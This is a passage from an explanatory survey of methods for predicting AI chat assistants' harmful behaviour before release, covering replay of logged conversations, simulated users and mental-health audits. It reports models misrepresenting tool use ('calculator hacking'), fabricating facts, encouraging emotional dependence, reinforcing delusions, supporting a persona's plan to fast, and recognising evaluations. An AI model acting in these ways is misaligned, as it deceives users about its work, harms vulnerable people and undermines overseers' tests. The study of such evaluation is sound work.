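4. Fix a judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies that it flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Because the method samples messages, not conversations, it forecasts a per-turn rate.

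The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments. For GPT-5.4, the judge checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence, and lying about using tools. It graded only the last reply in each conversation.

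Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One, which covered only disallowed content, used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that every rate would match the previous model's.

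### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts. Its one error was predicting a fall in sexual content for GPT-5.2, when the rate rose by two-thirds. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with replay right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

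The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
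| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation with the actual rates of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

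Overall, replay did not predict rates better than assuming that they would stay the same. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine. A developer would most want a warning about the large changes, but doesn't know before release which rates will change.

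The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that this would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

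The automated search for new misbehaviour did better. A retrospective search of replayed conversations found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. But this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect replay at this scale to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Where the errors came from

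A forecast can be wrong because the replay setting differs from the live product, or because the old prefixes differ from the conversations people have with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. Any gap between that result and GPT-5.4's actual rate is due to the setting, or "environment", and any gap between that result and the one on GPT-5.2's prefixes is due to the prefixes.

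The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated replies with different software from the live product's. It has since fixed this.

Tools are harder to reproduce. A web search may return different results a month later, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model imitate the tools in replays of coding sessions by OpenAI staff. This model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool output. When a judge was given a real session and a replayed one and tried to identify the real one, it chose the replay 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model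 didn't have these aids, the judge chose the replay 11.6% of the time.

Newer prefixes may also help. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week with a single model than from one model to the next. Updates to the hidden instructions may explain some of that variation.

Models rarely identify replayed conversations as tests, which is a clear advantage because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Asked to classify conversations as real or as tests, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests. Its reasoning also explicitly mentioned being evaluated slightly less often in replays (0.007%) than in real use (0.018%). A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises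 prompt models to reason about being evaluated, and that these surprises are rarer in replay without simulated tools.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's logs, so the team also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the judge couldn't see it, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

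Some forecasts were much less accurate than these averages. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Errors were far larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. However, the old conversations did elicit calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though that behaviour did not exist when the conversations took place.

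An outside analyst would probably do somewhat worse than this, because Sheahan and Carroll generated the replies with OpenAI's full set of safety systems, and the API may not include all of them. WildChat conversations are also short, so they contain little of the harm that takes many turns to develop. About 67% of those in the sample had one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

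### What replay estimates

In the language of Markov decision processes, replay estimates the average harm of X's next reply in the states that Y's conversations reached:

E<sub>*s*~Y, *a*~X</sub>[ *h*(*s*, *a*) ]

X's actual per-turn harm rate has the same form, but uses states from X's own conversations. The two can differ greatly, as they do for assistants A and B in the earlier example, where B escalates less often but recovers slowly.

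In A's conversations, 97.2% of turns are ordinary and 2.8% are escalated. If B takes over for one step after a randomly chosen turn, the next turn is escalated with probability 0.972 × 0.01 + 0.028 × 0.90, or 3.5%. If A continues instead, the probability is 0.972 × 0.02 + 0.028 × 0.30, or 2.8%. The table gives the same calculation for B's conversations.

| Source of the conversations | Next turn harmful with A | Next turn harmful with B |
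|---|---|---|
| A's logs | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| B's logs | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Replaying B on A's logs makes B look only slightly worse than A, although B's harm rate in its own conversations is 9.1%, more than three times A's. B handles escalated turns badly, but A's conversations contain few of them. Replaying A on B's logs raises A's measured rate from 2.8% to 4.5%, because A has to respond to escalations that it would have ended sooner.

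These figures include the user's decision to stay or leave. In an actual replay, the user has already sent the next message, so the new assistant can't influence that decision. B's rate on A's logs would then be 3.1%, even closer to A's own rate.

Short conversations can reverse the ranking. If B takes over after just the first or second turn of A's conversations, the next turn is harmful 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for A. Hardly any conversations have escalated by then, so the comparison mostly reflects B's lower chance of starting an escalation. A replay on WildChat could favour an assistant like B for the same reason.

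### The performance difference identity

A standard result shows exactly what replay leaves out. Suppose Y writes the first *k* replies in a conversation and X writes the rest. If *k* is 0, the expected total harm is *H*(X). If *k* is larger than the number of turns, it is *H*(Y). Raising *k* by one changes who writes a single reply, with Y still writing everything before it and X everything after it. Adding up the effects of all these changes gives the performance difference identity:

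*H*(X) − *H*(Y) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E<sub>Y</sub>[ Σ<sub>*a*</sub> (π<sub>X</sub>(*a*|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) − π<sub>Y</sub>(*a*|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)) *Q*<sub>X</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*) ]

E<sub>Y</sub> is the average over Y's conversations. As before, *Q*<sub>X</sub> is the expected harm from a reply onwards when X writes the rest of the conversation. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves the identity in this form and credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

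With γ at 1, *Q*<sub>X</sub> has two parts:

*Q*<sub>X</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *h*(*s*, *a*) + E[ *V*<sub>X</sub>(*s*′) ]

Replay measures the contribution of *h*. The analyst subtracts the average score of Y's logged replies from the average score of X's replies to the same prefixes, then multiplies the difference by Y's average number of turns. Replay leaves out the contribution of *V*<sub>X</sub>, the later harm in the states that the replies lead to.

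In the example, A's conversations average five turns, and B's next-turn harm on A's logs is 0.69 percentage points higher than A's. Replay therefore measures a difference of 5 × 0.0069, or 0.035 units of harm per conversation. This is a tenth of the full difference between the two assistants, which is 0.349.

The analyst could try to fill the gap by using Y's logs to predict the harm that follows each new reply. But those logs show what happens when Y, rather than X, continues the conversation. In the example, using these predictions raises the estimated difference only from 0.035 to 0.051, because A's logs contain mostly short escalations.

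*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the more familiar version of the identity, which averages over X's states and uses the later harm that Y would do. This version doesn't solve the problem before X is released, because nobody has had a conversation with X yet.

Replay doesn't show how users would have responded to the other assistant, but this matters less when the two assistants behave similarly. *Muesli* (2021), a reinforcement learning paper, similarly notes that, in training, the effect of visiting different states stays small if the new policy's choices remain close to the old one's. Replay should therefore work better for successive versions of one assistant than for products from different companies.

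OpenAI's results suggest how large this effect can be between two successive models. The error due to old prefixes was at most a factor of about 2.5, for one kind of misbehaviour, though it also reflects any change in users between the two periods. This is almost as large as in the example, which was built to make the effect obvious and where the corresponding figures for B are 3.5% and 9.1%, a factor of 2.6.

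### Whether simulating more turns would help

One remedy is to continue each replayed conversation for several turns, with another model playing the user. Williams and colleagues tried simulating multiple turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

This is reassuring for misbehaviour that a single reply can contain, such as a hateful joke or a false claim to have run a search, which covers most of the 20 kinds they tracked. A better account of the later turns also can't help much while errors in the environment are larger than the effect it is meant to capture.

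The finding may not apply to harm that builds up slowly, because a few extra turns might reveal little of it. In the example, B does 1.25 times as much harm as A in the turn after it takes over one of A's conversations, and 1.6 times as much over the next three turns. Over whole conversations of its own, B does 3.5 times as much. A team that compared one turn with three could reasonably conclude that the extra turns added little, and miss most of the difference between A and B.

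The GPT-5.4 forecasts offer weak evidence of this problem. Encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions are the two tracked behaviours that most resemble the gradual harms psychiatrists describe. Replay predicted that both would fall slightly, but encouraging dependence rose by a factor of 2.5 and reinforcing delusions by about half. If GPT-5.4 drew users into closer relationships over many turns, GPT-5.2's prefixes would not show it. However, the forecast for harassment was also much too low, and differences in the environment or the users could explain all three errors. Replay may also be unreliable for harmful plans that users split into innocent-looking steps, because each of the assistant's answers affects what the user can ask next.

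### When the user's later messages are fixed

An analyst can get more than one new reply from each conversation by replaying every turn. Suppose the logged assistant advised a user to phone an estranged sister, and the user's next message reports that the sister hung up. If the new assistant would have advised waiting, the analyst has to decide whether to show it the logged advice or its own when it answers that message.

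One option is to show the new assistant its own earlier replies along with the user's logged messages. The conversation may then stop making sense. For example, the user might report making a phone call that the new assistant had advised against. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of voice assistants, avoids this method because even a slight change in an early reply can make the recorded follow-ups meaningless. It gives every model the same complete history and grades only the final reply.

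EUDAIMONIA, the test of socially harmful behaviour described earlier, also keeps the original history but grades a new reply at every turn. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on opening messages and 16 on 229 longer conversations from WildChat, which contain 541 user messages in total. For each new reply, the model is given the real conversation up to that point, including ChatGPT's earlier replies, so the text stays coherent and every model responds to the same history. Grok-4.7 did best, with at least one violation in 39% of the conversations, and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview did worst, with 95%.

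These percentages don't estimate harm in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues started with 55,207 conversations that began with a clean reply from ChatGPT and kept only those in which a later ChatGPT reply broke one of their rules. They then added checks for other rules that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash broke in the same conversations. GPT-4o ranks eighth of the 16 models on the checks based on ChatGPT's violations, but second on the added ones. The two sets of checks emphasise different rules, which may explain part of this difference. Still, choosing conversations by one assistant's failures can put similar models at a disadvantage.

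ChatGPT's earlier replies could also influence the models' style. In the longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rule against imitating casual human speech in 86% of the relevant checks, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. Claude may be chatty in any long conversation, or it may have copied the tone of ChatGPT's replies. Telling these explanations apart would require conversations that Claude had conducted from the start. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how a model answers a real conversation state, not how its own earlier replies would have changed the conversation.

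*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an inherited history can matter. It tests whether a model keeps track of changing requirements from a simulated user who reacts to each reply. For instance, a beginner's spreadsheet project gradually grows into a large software system, and the model should eventually point out that the proposed deadline is unrealistic. Chen and colleagues paired models that had passed a scenario with models that had failed it. They then gave one model in each pair the other's conversation and had it write only the final reply, as in OpenAI's method.

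Models that had failed in their own conversations passed 62.5% of the time when given another model's successful conversation. When given an unsuccessful one, models that had originally passed failed 60.4% of the time. No results changed when models were given their own earlier conversations. When only the user messages were reused and the tested model wrote all the replies, messages from the other model's conversation turned 45.8% of failures into passes and 54.2% of passes into failures. Messages from the model's own earlier conversation changed 3.6% of results.

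The scenarios test whether models complete tasks correctly, and the final reply in each is designed to depend on everything before it. The effect is therefore probably much smaller for harm that a single message can provoke. But for harm that develops gradually, the results suggest that a replay score can reflect the assistant that produced the log as much as the one under test. This is hard to see from the average pass rate, which in a separate comparison on 200 cases was 32.5% with fixed histories, 35.0% with reused user messages and 36.5% with the user who reacted to each reply.

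## Simulated users compared with real users

Replay stops after one reply because the log doesn't contain the user's reaction to the new assistant's reply. A user simulator, usually a language model playing the user, can supply that reaction and continue the conversation to its end. If the conversation is modeled as a Markov decision process, the simulator takes the place of the unknown transition probabilities. An analyst can then use simulated conversations to estimate any assistant's expected cumulative harm.

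Simulators also let researchers test every assistant with the same kinds of user, which removes a major obstacle to comparing logs. Researchers can test how an assistant responds to a mental health crisis without exposing anyone in crisis to the assistant.

The estimates can only be as accurate as the simulated reactions. Simulated users are usually more cooperative, more talkative and less likely to give up than real people. Tests with simulated users can still rank assistants fairly well on some tasks, but none of the comparisons below tested whether they rank assistants correctly by harm.

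### How to build a simulator

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, describe each simulated message as a random draw:

*u*<sub>*t*</sub> ~ π<sub>user</sub>( · | *I*, *S*, *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

Here *I* is what the user knows and wants, *S* is the user's way of writing, and *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the conversation so far. The assistant sees only the messages and has to infer the rest, as it would with a real user. To build a prompted simulator, the analyst writes a persona, a goal and a style into the instructions of an ordinary language model. The alternative is to train a model on logs to write user messages, as UserLM was trained on WildChat.

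A simulator also needs a rule for when to end a conversation. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, made their simulated users continue for four turns, then let them end the conversation by producing a special marker, and cut off any conversation still going after ten turns. The rule affects the total harm measured. For example, a test that stopped at the first harmful reply would miss most of the harm from assistant B in the worked example.

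### Easier to deal with than real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on τ-bench, which uses simulated customers to test customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The people and the simulators worked through the same 165 tasks, such as changing a booking, with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

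Simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They volunteered details that people left out and were less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and users' ratings into an index of similarity to real users, from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings made GPT-5 mini more lifelike in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

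The people in this study all talked to one agent, so the results show that simulators can inflate success rates but don't show whether they would rank several agents wrongly. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on the shop tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the simulator. The simulators were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, an error that an average over all users could hide.

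Liu and colleagues found similar problems in conversations more varied than customer service, where users have a fixed goal. Their framework, realsim, uses about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in 16 domains, including mental health, travel and job applications. They extracted the user's task from each conversation, gave it to seven simulators, and compared the results with the real conversations on eight dimensions. The table shows some of these dimensions. Distance in the table is total variation distance, which is 0% if two distributions are identical and 100% if they don't overlap.

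| User | Words per conversation | Turns | Distance in feedback to the assistant | Distance in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 7.0 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.4 | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, generic persona | 418 | 7.0 | 45.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 5.0 | 27.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2, persona fitted to the task | 2,102 | 7.0 | 27.3% | 91.5% |

The prompted simulators gave more praise and disclosed more about themselves than real people did. Giving GPT-5.2 a detailed persona made its disclosures less realistic. It matched real users' average number of turns but wrote 14 times as many words. Its conversations also tended to be longer in the domains where real ones were shorter.

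UserLM came closest on most measures, though it had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from its training source. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that most simulators trained on logs sound more natural than prompted ones but cover less of the task they were given. Real conversations still had a 28.2% lead in naturalness over the best simulator, UserLM-2.0.

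### A medical trial that simulated patients failed to predict

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers gave medical scenarios from a set of ten to 1,298 people in the UK. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use any sources they liked. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

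Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. This was partly because people left out necessary information, as they did in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, so people also overlooked good advice.

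The team then replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using the models. Their choices also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

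The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios would cause trouble. In scenarios where simulated patients were ten percentage points more accurate in choosing care, real people were only two to three points more accurate. Simulated patients' accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated to real people's. Three models are too few to test whether simulation ranks models correctly, but the trial shows a harm that simulation can miss. An assistant that gives sound advice to users who describe everything clearly may give dangerous advice to those who leave something out.

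### Where simulators rank assistants well

SimulatorArena reported a much better result for simulators. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models for maths tutoring or writing documents. The participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o played users with the same tasks and also rated the assistants in these simulated conversations. The team divided the ratings for each task into 27 groups, by model and by the difficulty of the problem or the type of document.

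With a basic prompt, the simulated and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of each user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The tutoring profiles described habits such as asking for clarification, and the writing profiles also covered the user's preferences and background. GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing, so the tutoring result with profiles is close to the limit set by using GPT-4o as the judge. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with five to seven dollars for a real one.

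This result is compatible with the failures on τ-bench and in the medical trial, because a simulator that overstates every assistant's performance by a similar amount can still rank the assistants correctly.

However, some features of the test made ranking easier. The models varied widely in quality, and in the writing task people rated all but two weak models about the same. In the flight-booking test of ENIGMA described earlier, a simulated customer also did much worse when the comparison included only reasonably good agents. GPT-4o wrote the profiles from the users' real conversations, so the profiles may already have reflected how well the assistant had served each user. An unreleased assistant has no such conversations. The test also did not cover harm, which is much rarer than an unsatisfying maths lesson.

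### Simulated audits of mental health risks

Researchers have used simulated users to look for harm directly. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six intentions, such as seeking approval for something risky, to create 30 user profiles. Its system, SIM-VAIL, runs on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model tests another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile three times with each of nine models, in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including validating false beliefs and encouraging dependence.

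Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. The two Grok models behaved much like the others with simulated users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far worse with those who had mania.

The team also measured how one reply affects later ones. In about 500 conversations containing a reply that scored at least 7 for concern, they replaced the first such reply with a safer version. The same simulated user and model then continued both versions of the conversation. Replies after the safer version scored about 0.4 points lower, and the difference had not clearly faded after five turns. Replay leaves out this later effect. The estimate depends on whether real users would have reacted to the safer reply as the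 simulated users did.

The study's published *Peer Review File* shows why the team added this experiment. One reviewer argued that rising scores did not prove that the user and chatbot were influencing each other, because a chatbot might escalate whatever the user said. Another reviewer considered the human validation insufficient, and the editors asked for more.

In response, the team recruited 27 doctors to rate 375 exchanges without knowing which model had written the replies. The doctors' ratings of concerning behaviour correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with each other's. The judge therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was modest in both cases.

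The doctors also rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine. But individually plausible messages can still come from an unrealistic population of users. A high quality score is even weaker evidence that simulated users are realistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge scored simulated users above a set of human reference dialogues (0.85 versus 0.77), partly because it gave longer conversations higher scores.

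A reviewer also questioned the ten-turn limit, since some users in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages. Another concern was that the simulated user could end a conversation as soon as the model failed. Weilnhammer and colleagues continued these conversations to the tenth turn and found little difference, but this doesn't show what would happen in much longer conversations.

Another weakness of the ranking is that Claude models both played the users and judged the replies. With GPT-5 in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's original 3.02, but the two figures come from different simulators and judges, and the team did not rerun the other models. Judges also scored their own model's replies more leniently than other judges did. Claude's lead is large enough that favouritism probably doesn't explain all of it.

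### Replika and Character.ai

SIM-VAIL tested models through an API, so its results may not apply to the finished products. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the companion app Replika itself, with a program that operated it through a web browser. Gemini 2.5 Flash played nine personas, who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, or belonged to the incel community, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of relationships.

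A clinical psychologist selected the persona descriptions, and the personas filled in standard questionnaires so that their answers could be checked against their conditions. Each persona first exchanged 40 rounds of small talk with Replika, so that the account had a history. It then went through 25 scenarios designed to bring up risky subjects. Another model checked every message for consistency with the persona before the program sent it.

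GPT-5 judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies to be harmful. The rate was 26.6% for personas with eating disorders, and about 66% after a persona said it intended to do something risky. Most of these replies were warm. When one persona planned to eat nothing for a day, Replika promised to support the plan. Juneja and Lomidze then used the same personas and scenarios with another companion app, Character.ai, and 35.7% of its replies were harmful.

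Differences between users can't explain the gap between the apps, which is the main advantage of this design over a comparison of logs. The size of the gap is less certain, because GPT-5 disagreed with human labels on 33 of 250 replies, almost as many as the 38 harmful replies expected in a sample of that size at Replika's published rate. The scenarios also concentrate on dangerous subjects, so neither app's rate of harmful replies describes ordinary use.

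### How errors compound

Errors in simulated messages can add up over a conversation. Suppose the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next message is at most ε, whatever has happened so far. This means the simulated probability of any kind of message differs from the real one by at most ε. Leaving the conversation counts as a message. Suppose also that the opening messages are real and each turn's harm score lies between 0 and 1.

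The average harm in the opening turn is then correct. One simulated message changes the course of the conversation with a probability of at most ε, and *t* − 1 simulated messages do so with a probability of at most (*t* − 1)ε. The average harm at turn *t* is therefore wrong by at most (*t* − 1)ε. Over *T* turns, the error in expected cumulative harm is at most:

ε(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*T* − 1)) = ε*T*(*T* − 1)/2

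With an ε of 0.01 and 20 turns, the bound is 1.9. In the worked example, the totals for assistants A and B over 20 turns differ by only 0.23. The bound would guarantee the correct ranking of A and B only if ε were below about 0.0006.

But the bound describes the worst case, in which a single wrong message turns a harmless conversation into one with the maximum harm at every later turn. The exact error is:

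*Ĥ* − *H* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E[ Σ<sub>*u*</sub> (*P̂*(*u*|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) − *P*(*u*|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)) *V̂*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *u*) ]

*P̂* and *P* are the probabilities that the simulated and the real user will write message *u*. *V̂* is the expected harm after that message if the simulated user continues the conversation, and E is the average over real conversations. A wrong message therefore changes the total only if it leads to more or less harm than the right one would have. For example, a simulated user who is too polite may not change it. If no message leads to more than 1.5 units of later harm and conversations average five turns, which is roughly true of assistant A, an ε of 0.01 can change the total by at most 0.01 × 5 × 1.5, or 0.075.

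### When the ranking survives

A simulator can get both assistants' totals wrong and still rank the assistants correctly. The table shows two different errors applied to the worked example.

| Simulated users | Harm with A | Harm with B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave like real users | 0.14 | 0.49 | A |
| Are half as likely to leave after each turn | 0.33 | 1.42 | A |
| Calm down as readily with B as with A | 0.14 | 0.07 | B |

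If simulated users are half as likely to leave as real users, both totals more than double, but A still comes out safer. B comes out safer if the simulator uses A's rates of leaving and calming down after an escalated turn for both assistants. B's only weakness is that its users stay escalated, and this simulator leaves that out. For ranking assistants, matching users' average behaviour matters less than reproducing how their behaviour differs between assistants.

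### Checking a simulator against logs

Logs of existing assistants can reveal these errors before anyone relies on a simulator. Message length is the easiest thing to compare, but correcting it can make other measures less realistic. When Dou and colleagues told their simulated maths students to write within a set range of lengths, the average message fell from 90 words to 21, much closer to the human average of 16. But the number of turns rose from 7.3 to 9.7, further from the human average of 7.8. The number of turns probably matters more than message length for measuring cumulative harm.

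A stricter check gives the simulator the start of a real conversation and compares its next message with the one the user actually wrote. Errors from earlier simulated messages can't affect this comparison. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) applied this check to 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid.

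The simulator imitated buyers well but made customers who did not buy too interested. Among these non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The simulated non-buyers were also weighing the offer in 40.1% of messages, compared with 21.9% for the real ones. Adding an instruction that the customer could lose interest cut the average error to a fifth, but it also made the simulated buyers less interested than the real ones. A simulator therefore needs to match which customers leave as well as the average leaving rate, especially if those who would leave a manipulative assistant differ from those who would stay.

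In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used the same kind of check on WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a user's opinion. The table shows how often the users who replied disputed what the assistant said or insisted on their own view.

| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
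| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Real people, smaller sample | 21.2% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, smaller sample | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back far more often than real people do, but like them, it did so more after a challenge than after an endorsement. Luna's overall rate was closer to the human one, but it pushed back about as often after an endorsement as after a challenge. Its error after endorsements is 19 percentage points, so its ε must be at least 0.19, far above the 0.01 in the calculation above.

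As a simulated user, Luna seemed to react mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a judge model considered wrong, Luna disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. Luna often argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. This could seriously distort a test of whether assistants reinforce delusions, because the simulated user may supply the correction that the assistant failed to give, making a flattering assistant look safer than it is.

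Showing Luna examples of real users' messages brought its overall rate closer to theirs but did not make it distinguish challenges from endorsements. The comparison relies on language models to label the messages. Huang tried two other judges. Luna was again less sensitive than real users with one, but there was almost no difference with the other.

### Continuing real conversations

An analyst can limit the error from simulation by starting with a prefix of a real conversation. The new assistant answers the last logged message, and the simulator writes the user's messages after that. If the analyst scores five replies, only four simulated messages come between them, and the worst-case error with an ε of 0.01 is 0.1 instead of 1.9. Prefixes that end late in long conversations also let the analyst study states that a simulator might never reach from an opening message.

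This hybrid still relies on conversation prefixes from another assistant and misses any harm after the last simulated turn. OpenAI's preliminary attempt at this method did not noticeably improve its forecasts.

The analyst can test the hybrid against the logs by having the logged assistant continue prefixes of its own conversations with a simulated user, then comparing the harm in those continuations with the harm in the real ones. With logs from two assistants, the analyst can also check whether the simulator reproduces the difference in harm between them, which is necessary for ranking them.

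Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Researchers could do this for tasks such as booking flights or writing documents, but they could not ethically ask people in a psychotic episode to test a chatbot that might make it worse. For the most serious harms, they therefore have to check simulated results against conversations that have already taken place.

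## Turning the estimates into a ranking

Someone choosing between assistants needs to know their order, which can be right even when the estimates are wrong. But a ranking doesn't show the size of the differences. Assistants with 0.10, 0.11 and 0.50 units of harm per conversation rank first, second and third, although the first two are nearly equal. The order also depends on the unit, the scoring rules and the judge, so a ranking should come with an explanation of how easily it would change.

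### Choosing the unit

British travel statistics for 1990–2000 show how much the unit can matter. Flying caused 0.05 deaths per billion kilometres and driving caused 3.1, but per billion journeys the figures were 117 for flying and 40 for driving. The same can happen with assistants, as in this invented example:

| | Assistant K | Assistant L | Assistant M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies per 1,000 turns | 2 | 1 | 3 |
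| Turns per conversation | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Harmful replies per 1,000 conversations | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Conversations per user per month | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| Harmful replies per 1,000 users per month | 240 | 120 | 180 |
| Number of users | 1 million | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Harmful replies per month, all users | 240,000 | 1.2 million | 90,000 |

The assistants rank in a different order under each of the four units, and each assistant is the safest by at least one of them. Total harm across all users mostly reflects an assistant's popularity. A regulator can use it to decide where to look first, but it doesn't help someone choose an assistant.

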